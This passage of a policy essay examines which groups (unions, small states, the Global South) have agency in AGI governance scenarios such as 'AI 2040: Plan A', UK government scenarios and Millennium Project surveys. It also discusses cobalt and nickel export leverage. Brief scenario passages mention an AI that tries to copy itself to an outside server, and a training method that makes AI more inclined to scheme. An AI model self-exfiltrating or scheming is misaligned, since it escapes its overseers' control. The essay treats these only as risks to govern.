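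The payments are harder to judge. Plan A says in the footnote that the real wealth of the average human rises about 200-fold, partly because of the citizen's dividend, but this average doesn't show how the gains are divided among countries. The United States and China now produce a little over two-fifths of world output. If their economies grew about 460-fold and no other economy grew at all, world output would still rise about 200-fold. The dividend goes to Americans, so a farmer in Malawi depends instead on the share that the two powers have offered her government and on what her government does with it.

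Alexander's account also gives those governments no way to claim more. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, complains more broadly that the plan is only half a deal, with much detail on making computing power visible and no actual procedures for making decisions, though it welcomes the plan's openness about research. It is unclear how Washington and Beijing would settle a disagreement about how fast to raise the limit, and an observer that disagreed with both would be in an even weaker position.

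### Countries that could say no

Alexander's claim that other countries are unnecessary does not fit the rest of the plan, which requires every country to declare its chips and stop training. It also requires some countries to accept inspectors and Mongolia to accept most of America's data centres.

Mongolia, a country of about 3.5 million people between China and Russia, would have to provide land and a huge amount of electricity for American data centres that China might one day bomb. It could reasonably ask a high price, and it has bargained hard over big projects before. In 2022 the mining company Rio Tinto and its partner agreed to write off $2.4 billion that Mongolia owed for its stake in a copper mine, after years of complaints that the country was getting too little. Mongolia's bargaining position was stronger because the mine was already there. Its parliament would have similar leverage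 once the data centres had moved to Mongolia, although the United States and China could threaten to build the next ones in another country near China.

The plan is just as awkward for Taiwan, which would have to let in inspectors from China despite China's claim to the island. Alexander says new chips are easy to control because the factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The United States and China would both audit those factories, including TSMC's. Perhaps Washington could make Taiwan agree to this, but it is a bigger request than tightening export rules.

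The plan's openness would also make other countries more powerful. They may be unable to do much with AI in 2029, but by 2035 they would have access to published algorithms, as well as their own companies and data centres. One LessWrong commenter imagined an Indian company making its AI smarter with a new training method but publishing too little for others to check it. In this scenario, India's lenient regulator has already approved the method, and European and American companies copy it before officials have finished discussing it. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about overly persuasive Brazilian AI and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time tests suggest that the method makes AI more inclined to scheme, the President would have to threaten other leaders to reverse its adoption.

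In that story, the Indian regulator constrains everybody, including Washington. The commenter expected national regulators to slow progress by no more than half. This is a serious problem for the plan, because its supporters can't rely on openness alone to slow research. Another participant in the debate reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. In their summary of Kokotajlo's interview, Rodriguez and Cox list keeping power out of a few hands among the plan's aims. Spreading AI development across many countries serves that aim, but it also gives the most permissive countries considerable influence over the pace.

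Some critics went further and called chip tracking a global panopticon. Alexander answered in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, complaining that technologists tend to think only a world dictatorship could enforce what Washington regards as normal regulation. He has a point about private citizens, since few of them own AI chips. For a small country, the bigger worry is that two foreign governments would decide what its companies may build.

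On these accounts of Plan A, the grades come out like this:

| Group | Part in the story | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| American voters | Press the candidates about AI, then adopt the dividend | Constraint on the deal, decider on the dividend |
| American workers | Lose their jobs and receive the dividend | Affected population |
| Unions and campaigners | None in Alexander's account | Absent |
| Mongolia and Taiwan | Host data centres and admit inspectors | Affected population, with leverage they do not use |
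| Most of the Global South | Follows the rules and receives benefits | Affected population |

Chinese workers and campaigners are also missing from Plan A. Friedman criticises the AI Futures Project for suggesting that power would not concentrate in China by default. He says this may be true of power over the world's leading technology, but AI could still strengthen the Communist Party's control over people in China. Under Plan A, each government shares out its own country's gains, so the Party would decide how much Chinese workers receive.

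### Who has to agree

A plan to move America's data centres to Mongolia needs Mongolia's parliament to vote for it. This is a reason to hold recommendations to a higher standard than forecasts, since a plan fails if the people it relies on refuse. Fairness is another reason, because the plan would bind people who had no part in making it.

Plan A could be defended on the grounds that every recommendation imagines its own adoption. It mentions climate bodies among its precedents, and nobody expects a roadmap to zero emissions to prove that governments will follow it. Plan A also asks critics to compare it with existing plans, most of which are far vaguer. Both points are fair, and they justify assuming a wise president in 2029. The rest of the story is harder to justify this way, because Plan A presents what happens after the deal as a prediction. Americans would elect a president in 2032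 and 2036, with most jobs disappearing in between, and either winner could abandon the deal, so predicting that it survives until 2040 requires predicting what those voters will do.

The case for consulting other countries is stronger because they share the danger if the deal fails. Forethought says that Plan A lets computing power build up while restricting what companies may do with it. If the deal collapsed, AI could then improve much faster than if there had been no deal. Forethought considers this a minor drawback if disaster was almost certain anyway. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent to begin with, and no sudden leap in AI was coming, the plan could make matters much worse. Brazil or Nigeria might accept that risk, but at present "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends that two other countries accept it on their behalf.

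Smaller states can have a say in a treaty without 190 governments writing the first draft. The Soviet Union and the United States presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, and countries without nuclear weapons then demanded changes. They won firmer rights to peaceful nuclear technology, a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The bargaining took less than a year, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. India still thought the terms unfair, refused to sign, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

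The AI Futures Project has invited others to improve on Plan A. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) asks for competing scenarios, including ones that lay out a different plan in as much detail as Plan A. He links to six existing proposals that others could develop this way, including essays by Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a paper from OpenAI and the White House's AI action plan. All six come from the United States, and none was written by a union.

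## Scenarios by governments and foresight institutes

Unions and small states might be missing from AGI scenarios because nobody asked them to help write one. If so, scenarios whose writers consulted more widely should include more actors. Three projects allow a rough test of this, because each has published an account of whom it consulted.

British civil servants wrote the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five versions of the world in 2030 so that departments can test their policies against them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also sets out five scenarios. The Millennium Project (2026), a Washington think tank with over 70 local groups around the world, published five scenarios of how AGI governance could unfold by 2035. All three sets are planning aids, and the British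 and Brussels teams decline to say how likely theirs are.

### Who took part

The Government Office for Science held workshops with 13 government bodies and took advice from 16 outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and several academics and think tank researchers. None of the 16 represented a union. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits, was not among the 13 bodies, although job losses are a central theme of the scenarios.

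The Centre for Future Generations invited people from universities, government and civil society, and excluded anyone with direct ties to industry. It says 20 experts took part and names 18, including three of its own senior fellows. The list also includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who were writing *AI 2027*, which had about a hundred commenters of its own. Two others, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, also advised the British government, so the two panels overlap.

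The Centre also met regularly with researchers from civil society organisations in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group whose members criticise each other's drafts. These researchers work outside government and business, but they attend as specialists in AI scenarios, whereas a union official or the chair of a residents' association would answer to members.

The Millennium Project consulted far more people. It first questioned 55 "AGI leaders" from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia, and then opened a survey that drew participants from 65 countries.

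### Workers and the public

The Government Office for Science built its scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", important factors whose outcomes are uncertain, and scores each from 1 to 5. In 2026, after reviewers commented on the previous set, it made labour displacement a separate factor so that the scores would distinguish how widely people use AI from how AI affects jobs. The grades in the last column are this reference's own.

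| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | What the public does | Public's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Its opposition deters some organisations from using AI | Constraint |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Its expectations deter some uses, for example in healthcare | Weak constraint |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Trusts AI fairly well | Affected population |
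| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Holds large protests | Affected population |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Holds mass protests | Affected population |

In Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, populist parties campaign against AI. In Slow Burn this helps keep adoption low. In Transformation Economy, AI has become the decisive political issue, but adoption is still at its maximum because organisations that hold back lose out to those that adopt it. In Take-Off, somebody leaks a memo suggesting that the leading AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. The people in charge dismiss such concerns and carry on. A similar leak in *AI 2027* leads to the vote that decides between its two endings.

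The protesters fail partly because the Government Office for Science left out any action by the British government, so that departments could add their own policies and test the effects. That is sensible for civil servants, but protesters and voters usually win by getting a government to act, and here the government can't respond unless a reader adds a policy. The Office concedes that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led to government intervention, which these scenarios exclude. It also admits that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely used, though law or culture might prevent that.

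The role of workers is harder to grade. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but labour displacement scores 2 in the first and 4 in the second. In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power and "societal, practical, and legal considerations" keep people involved in most tasks. The Office does not explain whose considerations these are. They depend on people refusing diagnoses that no doctor has checked, defending licensing rules or bargaining over staffing levels, and unions do at least two of these things. Yet none of the five narratives mentions a union or a strike. Workers could be a constraint that makes the difference between the boom and the slump, but the narratives treat them as people affected by the outcome.

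Workers' choices make no difference in Transformation Economy or Take-Off, but their lost income can affect growth. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and weaker consumer spending cancels almost all the growth expected from AI, much as in Citrini Research's memo. In Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing despite even worse unemployment.

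The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, choosing those that were as independent of each other as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

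Two of the 16 factors it dropped are "public backlash" and "job loss". It defined a backlash as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It called this "upstream", meaning that it works through other factors, for instance by making a treaty more likely. It called job loss, defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment, "downstream" because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are.

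This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same cause twice, but it excluded the public's anger because it was a cause and workers' unemployment because it was an effect. Either can still appear in a story, though neither helped determine which stories the Centre would write. The British scores also cast some doubt on the treatment of job loss, because displacement differs by two points within each pair of scenarios that have the same capability. Those scores are expert judgements, not measurements, but if they are right, the number of jobs lost depends on much more than what AI can do.

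### Other countries and local communities

The British narratives name no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In Open Frontier, China becomes the main supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe, and gains power from other countries' dependence on it. Those countries should have some leverage, since American, European and Chinese companies compete on price for their business, but none of them uses it in the story.

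Britain does little better. In Transformation Economy, its profits flow overseas and its technology trade deficits weaken it in negotiations. In Take-Off, it has lost much of its influence. The scenarios are written for British officials, who can change this by adding a policy. The Government Office for Science also suggests that they ask how people in another part of the world would read the scenarios, and whether those people would prefer a different future. These are good questions, but British officials have to guess the answers.

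Europe has a larger role in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which gives each of its five scenarios two endings. In the Plateau scenario, technical limits slow AI down and American investment dries up. European governments announce projects worth billions of euros, and one country's leading company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders before the end of 2025. Unlike in *AI 2027*, Europe's choices matter here. In another scenario, Big AI, Europe stalls because its members disagree.

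Plateau also gives local communities a part in making AI. As developers learn to make models smaller, capable AI runs on ordinary phones and laptops. Grassroots organisations adapt published models to their own languages and cultures, pooling their efforts to train them. This is a larger role than Altman or Amodei offered poor countries in 2024. But the organisations still depend on companies to publish the models, and which of the story's two endings happens depends on whether one American company's enormous training run succeeds. They therefore fit the affected population grade, although they do better than most groups in it.

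In the darker ending, civil society groups call for regulation of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Governments refuse, especially in the EU, because open models help public services cope with ageing populations. In December 2027 a research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful model, and copies spread online. Hackers use them to attack shops, transport companies and city governments. Crowds protest in major capitals, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The United States, the EU and China then hurriedly ban the publication of large models.

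The research collective is a decider, a rare case of a small outside group changing the course of an AGI scenario. It can do so because its action is irreversible and needs nobody's permission, whereas the campaigners need governments to agree and get their regulation only after the damage is done. Absent countries also have a small effect, since mostly Western states attend the next AI summit and this damages hopes of wider cooperation. The Centre doesn't explain why the others stay away.

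The Centre's first draft assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict. People it consulted suggested that the two might instead settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings. It had sought experts on AI forecasting, Chinese AI policy, American national security and biotechnology. They improved the parts they knew about, but a specialist in labour relations might have asked what happened when companies announced the layoffs.

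### Who sets the questions

The Millennium Project warns in its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* against leaving the design of AGI governance to "a small circle of experts and powerful states". Its own study began with a similar group, since the research team wrote 22 questions for 55 leaders, none of them from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023) list the key themes in *Presentation of the Report Phase 1 by the Millennium Project* as how AGI might emerge, its values, regulation and control. The team then used the leaders' answers to draft 41 possible rules and five models of global governance.

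The Millennium Project then consulted a wider group through a Real-Time Delphi, a survey in which participants can read each other's comments and revise their answers until it closes. The survey ran for about six weeks at the end of 2023, and *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the results. The Project's later summaries give the number of people who assessed the rules as 335, but the report lists 338 who signed in and only 229 who answered any questions.

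Latin America accounted for 18.6 per cent of participants, more than twice its share of the world's population. Africa, which has almost a fifth of that population, accounted for 3 per cent, or between seven and ten people. About three-quarters of those who gave their gender were men. The local groups did much of the recruiting, and most participants were academics, consultants, officials or futurists. One came from Manageritalia, an Italian association that bargains for managers.

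The first question asked what "a UN AGI Agency" should require when it certifies national licences for non-military AGI. This wording assumes that somebody will build AGI, that a UN agency and national licences are the way to control it, and that military AGI is a separate matter. Respondents could score each of the 41 proposed rules out of ten and comment on it, but those who wanted no AGI at all had no rule to score. None of the rules concerns jobs, pay or the division of the gains. The closest one would require AGI to reinforce human development "rather than the commoditization of individuals".

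Some respondents noticed. One called the unwarranted assumptions behind some of the proposals "breathtaking", and another found the proposals too institutional in their thinking.

The last question was open, and asked people to describe a global system that they thought would work. The answers include:

- a UN agency in which no country has a veto
- auditors from countries that are not themselves deeply involved in AI
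- seats for affected communities, young people and people without technical training
- reviews of supply chains and of the gap between rich and poor
- free access to AGI

Most of the replies are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which came from poorer countries. Still, the proposal on auditors would let dozens of states constrain AGI rather than only be affected by it, and none of the 41 rules does that. The Millennium Project printed these suggestions at the back and left them out of its executive summary, explaining that they were too rich to condense.

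In 1969 the American planning scholar Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how much power people gain from them. She put consultation on the fourth rung, because those in charge listen but need not act. The survey fits that rung well, since its results were one of the inputs for scenarios that five people then wrote. Four of the five held posts in the Millennium Project when the work began. They are its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, the chair of its Venezuelan group, José Cordeiro, and the heads of its Bulgarian and British groups. The fifth is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Because the scenarios are about AGI governance, governments, developers and the United Nations are likely to be the main actors in them.

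Britain's health department also started with existing scenarios and consulted people afterwards. It interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about three of the government's scenarios, then refined the details but kept the underlying logic. Clinicians could correct how a scenario described a hospital in 2030, but they could not change the factors that had produced that scenario.

There is a case for starting with experts, because few people can usefully rate rules for a technology that nobody has explained to them, and 55 specialists can quickly list the technical problems. But the Millennium Project could have asked its open question first and put the most popular answers in the survey, so that respondents rated the veto and the auditors as well as the off-switch.

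### AGI as a goal that excludes

A survey on how to govern AGI also treats AGI as the thing to prepare for. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for a machine learning conference, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that aiming for AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is "normalized exclusion", in which shutting most communities and academic disciplines out of setting the goals of AI research comes to seem normal.

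Other traps on their list help to explain how this could happen. Because people use the same word, they seem to want the same thing, although researchers disagree about what AGI is. Treating the goal as purely technical hides the political choices in each definition. OpenAI, for instance, defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which makes economic value the measure of success. And because a general system could supposedly do anything, its developers can put off deciding which uses are worth having. When the goal seems agreed, technical and good for every purpose, there seems to be no reason to consult people such as nurses or farmers about it.

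These projects define AGI differently. The Millennium Project requires that it be able to edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems, while the Government Office for Science requires only human-level performance at most cognitive tasks. An AI that did every office job but could not edit its own code would meet only the second definition, but it would affect the people whose jobs it did in the same way under either.

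Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is vague too, but it at least prompts people to ask which human beings.

Dropping the term "AGI" would not be enough to bring unions and African governments into the scenarios. The Government Office for Science already tells officials not to fixate on AGI, partly because nobody agrees on a definition, and builds its scenarios on levels of capability instead, but they still leave out both groups. Scenario writers also have a reason to keep the term that researchers choosing their own goals do not, because companies have invested billions in building what they call AGI, and a forecast has to account for what those companies are trying to do, however badly they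 define it.

### Whether wide consultation makes scenarios vague

One argument for small writing teams is that more contributors produce duller and vaguer scenarios. When people with different interests have to approve the same sentence, the easiest solution is to cut the part about who loses. In the Millennium Project's survey, 56 per cent of respondents gave a score of 9 or 10 to the idea that a UN agency should be "agile enough to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI". Hardly anyone could object to that, but it doesn't specify what the agency would do. The five models of global governance were almost tied, with 41 to 51 per cent of respondents rating each one effective. A small team can write that Congress is too slow to matter, which gives readers a definite claim to dispute.

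However, the British scenarios are also vague about who does what, and far fewer people contributed to them. The Government Office for Science kept them broad so that any department could use them. When reviewers disagreed with the Centre for Future Generations' draft about war, the Centre wrote out both outcomes. How specific scenarios are seems to depend largely on whether the organisers average people's disagreements or turn them into separate stories.

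South Africa provides a precedent from outside AI. In 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, 22 people met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town to write scenarios for the next ten years. They included members of the African National Congress (ANC), trade unionists and business executives. They had to agree only on what could happen and why, not on which future they wanted. In one of their four scenarios, Icarus, a popular new government spends far more than it can afford and the economy crashes. Several of the people who wrote it belonged to the ANC, which expected to form the next government.

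## Scenarios written from the Global South

At Mont Fleur, South Africans wrote scenarios for their own country's future. Writers concerned with poorer countries have begun to do something similar for AGI. Some expect the rest of the world to stop needing these countries and bypass them. Others think these countries could use assets such as their markets and minerals to bargain for rules on dangerous AI.

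### Bypassed instead of exploited

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), L. Julián Lechuga López (New York University and its Abu Dhabi campus) and Luis Lara (Mila, an AI institute in Montreal) ask how AGI would affect people about whom computers hold very little data. They assume that AGI is possible, without saying when it might arrive, and that it would still need energy, computing power, good data and institutions able to act on its advice. Their most important assumption is that banks, insurers, buyers and ministries would come to rely on AI to decide who gets what.

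AI systems used this way would favour people they can check. Lechuga López and Lara call a person "machine-legible" if she has a stable identity, traceable transactions and output that a computer can measure and compare. A salaried accountant in São Paulo qualifies. A woman who sells tomatoes for cash in Lusaka does not, however good her tomatoes are. AI could harm her without taking her job:

1. A lender's AI can't estimate the risk of lending to her, so the lender refuses.
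2. Without the loan she buys and sells less, and leaves fewer records.
3. With so few records to go on, insurers, wholesalers and aid programmes turn her down too.
4. Each refusal makes the next one more likely.

They call this "managed exclusion", and it could come before automation. They expect routine office work to be automated early because it is already done on computers, but they expect much physical work to survive until robots are cheap and reliable. The tomato seller could lose access to credit years before a machine could run her stall.

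Lechuga López and Lara describe three futures. In the best, location stops mattering, and a remote village gets the same medical advice and teaching as a rich city. In the worst, a few regions or individuals control AGI and no longer need large populations. They think the most plausible future lies between these. In it, today's inequality deepens without a clear break, and informal businesses survive but gradually lose their connections to credit, insurance and government. In their account, exclusion increasingly depends on class as well as nationality, because rich people in poor countries would probably stay connected.

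In the worst future, machines would do the work more cheaply than people in poor countries. Nobody would gain by exploiting those people, but they would also lose the leverage that exploited workers still have. This differs from the extraction that decolonial critics describe, which two civil society coalitions condemn in a joint statement reported by Third World Network.

Lechuga López and Lara write that an AGI economy might need neither labour nor resources from poor regions, but also that land and natural resources would keep some relevance. These claims are not quite consistent, and the second is more plausible because robots and data centres need metal. Automated mines would take away the miners' leverage, but a government could still block exports of the metal.

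Their evidence for exclusion is also thin. Their maps of GDP per head, corruption and population show where poor people live, but not whether AI excludes them. Experience so far is mixed. M-Shwari, a Kenyan service that started in 2012, uses phone and mobile-money records to lend to people with no bank history, which has made some informal traders visible to lenders. India gave more than a billion people biometric identity numbers, which helped many of them open bank accounts, but some labourers lost food rations because scanners couldn't read their worn fingerprints. Lenders and officials chose which records to accept and what to do when a record was missing, and a government could weaken the loop by choosing differently.

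### Reached by AI anyway

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect AI to reach poor countries whether or not people there have work. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, which they thought likely within five to ten years. They wrote the paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The lead authors are Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi, and Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a former fellow there.

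Their economic argument resembles the problem Patel raised with Amodei, that poor countries can't catch up by selling cheap labour once machines can do the work. They expect companies to start by bringing offshored services, such as telemarketing and IT support, back home and automating them. They expect the same to happen to factory work as robots improve, and poor countries' export earnings to fall.

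Abungu and colleagues add five dangers: deadlier wars, lasting dictatorships, manipulation, the erosion of local cultures, and AI that escapes human control and kills people everywhere. Most of these arise only if AI reaches the Global South. They cite Myanmar as a precedent, where less than 1 per cent of people had internet access in 2011 and roughly 44 per cent did by 2020. The internet brought information and business opportunities, but also hate speech and disinformation that worsened ethnic violence.

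A country could therefore lose its call centres to AI and still face its use in drones, propaganda and surveillance. That seems more likely than complete neglect, because software spreads across borders much more easily than wages do. This exposure gives poor countries a reason to care about AI safety even if they never build a large model.

### No profits to tax

The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 2026 that countries without AI profits cannot fund support for people who lose their income. The American government could tax AI companies and pay the unemployed, but Malawi can't tax the profits that a Californian company makes in California.

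The figures support him. African governments collect an average of about 16 per cent of GDP in tax. At sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per head of roughly $1,500, that is about $240 a person each year, which has to cover schools, hospitals, police and debt. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040: Plan A* starts at $25,000. If these governments spent all their tax revenue on a dividend, they could pay about one per cent of that amount.

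A government could tax the use of AI instead, and Kenya already charges value-added tax on foreign digital services. But if Kenyans spent $1 billion a year on foreign AI, a 16 per cent tax would raise $160 million, or about $3 a person, and customers would probably bear much of it. Governments also face pressure not to tax foreign digital services. India dropped its 6 per cent tax on foreign companies' online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks with the United States, which had long objected to such taxes.

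Most of the money for a cushion would then have to come from abroad, as charity or as part of a deal. Rogoff's point makes bargaining more important, and poor countries could ask for this money as well as safety rules.

### Rules at the point of sale

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, is a plan for such bargaining, though it concerns safety and not income. It starts from the observation that most AI rules apply to the supply side, the companies that build and run models. Such rules depend on the few countries where those companies are based and work poorly once open models and cloud services make AI available elsewhere.

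Strategic Foresight Group proposes "demand-side governance", in which importing countries set conditions for any AI that operates in their markets. They could require risk assessments, certification or insurance, and refuse to buy systems that fell short. If several countries coordinated their conditions, those conditions could become a global norm. Brazil and South Africa would contribute large emerging markets, the United Arab Emirates its investment in AI infrastructure, and South Korea its technology and regulators.

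These countries would then press for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, limited to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists its five parts:

- an accord against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or could irreversibly escape human control
- common standards for identifying and managing extreme risks
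- an international exchange for reports of incidents and near misses
- a shared insurance facility, whose insurers would demand high safety standards
- a "two-key" system, under which the most dangerous scientific models need approval from an independent body as well as from the developer

The group's executive summary names consumer markets, digital infrastructure, finance and public procurement as sources of leverage. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) adds energy to the list. At the July launch in Geneva, which ICT4Peace co-hosted, a panel also discussed using minerals as leverage. None of these lists includes labour or data, although AI companies get both from poorer countries.

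Blocking access to a national market has worked against technology companies. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X in August 2024 for ignoring its orders, and X complied and paid its fines within about six weeks. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. X restricted the feature within days. Britain, the European Union and California were also pressing X, so the two countries weren't solely responsible for the change, but they acted first and restored access only after receiving assurances.

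These governments wanted a company to change a product it was already selling. The compact is also meant to prevent loss of control, which could happen before there is anything to sell. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its most dangerous models for its own use, so a Brazilian purchasing rule would not apply to them. Brazil could threaten to ban the company's other products, but the threat would have to be bigger, since the company would be giving up much more than one feature.

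India, Brazil and South Africa together produce about 6 per cent of world output at market exchange rates. A company that expected superintelligence within a year might well give up those markets. If the European Union joined, the share would be nearly a quarter. Populous countries may have more leverage than their output suggests, since OpenAI has offered Indians a free year of one of its cheaper plans, presumably because it values having them as users. Still, governments would have to keep a ban in place despite the anger of people who use the product.

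Importing countries can also expect retaliation. When President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025, his main complaint was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but he also cited Brazil's orders against American social media companies. Other governments will have noticed that such orders could affect the price of their exports.

Competition between AI suppliers gives South Africa bargaining power, Adams (2026) argues in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*. Adams reports that the Chinese company Huawei has offered African customers its cloud services together with DeepSeek's model, in some cases for over 90 per cent less than rival products. Microsoft plans to spend $300 million on cloud and AI infrastructure in South Africa by the end of 2027. Because both sides want its business, South Africa could ask for inspections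 or a say in the terms of access. Adams complains that the government's draft AI policy never specifies what the country wants in return.

### Congo's cobalt

The Democratic Republic of Congo has tested mineral leverage more openly than any other country in the Global South. It mined 230,000 of the world's 310,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, according to figures in Canadian Mining Journal's *Cobalt jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban* (2026). Most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys.

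Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026) reports that Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025, when a glut had pushed the price to a nine-year low. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027. The benchmark price rose from about $21,000 a tonne in early 2025 to $56,414 at the start of 2026, then began to fall in June. On 23 November 2026 the regulator announced a second ban, to begin a week later, and the price rose from $33,080 to $43,855 within days.

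Congo can move the world cobalt price by decree, but a higher price does not necessarily bring in more money. A country that cuts its exports by a fraction c needs the price to reach 1/(1 − c) times its old level to earn the same amount. Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) puts exports in the first half of 2026 at 41,100 tonnes, 59.1 per cent below the same period of 2024. Congo therefore needed a price about 2.4 times as high to earn what it had in the first half of 2024.

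| Benchmark price | Multiple of the early-2025 price | Value of reduced exports, compared with 2024's volume at the early-2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| $56,414 (start of 2026) | 2.7 | About 10% higher |
| $33,080 (23 November 2026) | 1.6 | About 36% lower |
| $43,855 (later that week) | 2.1 | About 15% lower |

This test is rough because Congo sells most of its cobalt half-processed, at a discount to the benchmark, and can later sell what it withholds now. The price might also have fallen further without the limits. But the gain depended on a price that lasted only a few months.

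One of Congo's rules seems to have weakened its bargaining position. Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) reports that miners would forfeit any first-half quota they hadn't used by 30 June. They hurried to ship, and June accounted for nearly half of the second quarter's exports. By September, Shanghai Metals Market expected bargaining power to shift towards Chinese buyers as the cargoes arrived.

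Congo can withhold cobalt at fairly low cost, because miners get much of it as a by-product of copper. The mining company Glencore cut its cobalt output by 52 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 and increasingly stored the metal in solution while it focused on copper. A ban on copper would cost Congo much more.

Congo used its cobalt export limits to raise prices and gain control over its mines, not to influence AI. Associated Press' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026) describes a partnership with the United States, signed in December 2025, that gives American investors the first chance to bid on designated mineral projects. The presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington on the same day. Armed groups held cities in eastern Congo, which was a more urgent concern for its government than a seat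 on an AI safety board.

Researchers disagree about how much power minerals bring. Gallage, in *Wealth without Agency*, uses Congo as an example of the constraints on resource-rich countries, while the Institute for Advanced Study's *Critical Minerals Workshop Summary Report* treats such countries as having agency. Congo's cobalt limits give some support to both views. Congo changed the price without anyone's permission, but China refines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and Chinese companies are the largest exporters from Congo.

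### Indonesia's nickel

Indonesia used its leverage to attract factories. It banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, so companies that wanted the ore had to process it there. By the government's count, exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to over $30 billion in 2022. The *Executive summary* of the International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook for critical minerals names Indonesia as the top refiner and the source of virtually all recent growth in refined nickel.

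This is a better result than Congo's, but it had drawbacks. Chinese companies own most of the refineries, many of which run on coal. Indonesia produced so much nickel that it helped push the price down, and mines in Australia closed as a result. The European Union won a case against the ore ban at the World Trade Organization in 2022, though Indonesia appealed and kept the ban. In July 2025, Indonesia agreed to lift restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States in return for a lower American tariff. Indonesian officials said this meant processed metal, not ore.

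Indonesia is also the second-largest producer of cobalt, which it gets as a by-product of nickel. When Congo restricts supply, Indonesian refineries earn more per tonne and have a reason to expand. A joint mineral strategy for the Global South would need Indonesia to limit its sales when they were most profitable.

Copper exporters tried something similar half a century ago. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) formed an organisation in 1967 and cut exports in the mid-1970s to raise the price. This hardly worked because other countries kept mining, scrap supplied part of the market, and the members needed foreign currency too badly to limit exports for long.

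### How much AI needs each metal

An export ban on a metal can slow AI only if AI hardware requires that metal and developers can't easily get it elsewhere. *Africa must not only fuel the AI revolution, it must shape it* (2026), a South African opinion piece in Daily Maverick, claims that cobalt dug by hand in Congo powers the servers that train AI. Data centres use batteries for backup power, but they can use lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel. Some advanced chips contain cobalt, but only in very thin layers.

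| Metal | Largest supplier | Data centres' or AI's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Congo, 74% of mining | Small; batteries without cobalt are available |
| Nickel | Indonesia, about 60% of mining | Small; batteries without nickel are available |
| Platinum-group metals | South Africa, about 88% of reserves | 200,000–300,000 ounces a year, roughly 1–1.5% of world demand |
| Copper | Chile, under a quarter of mining | Adds about 2% to demand by 2030 |
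| Rare earths | China, about 90% of refining | Adds about 3% to demand by 2030 |
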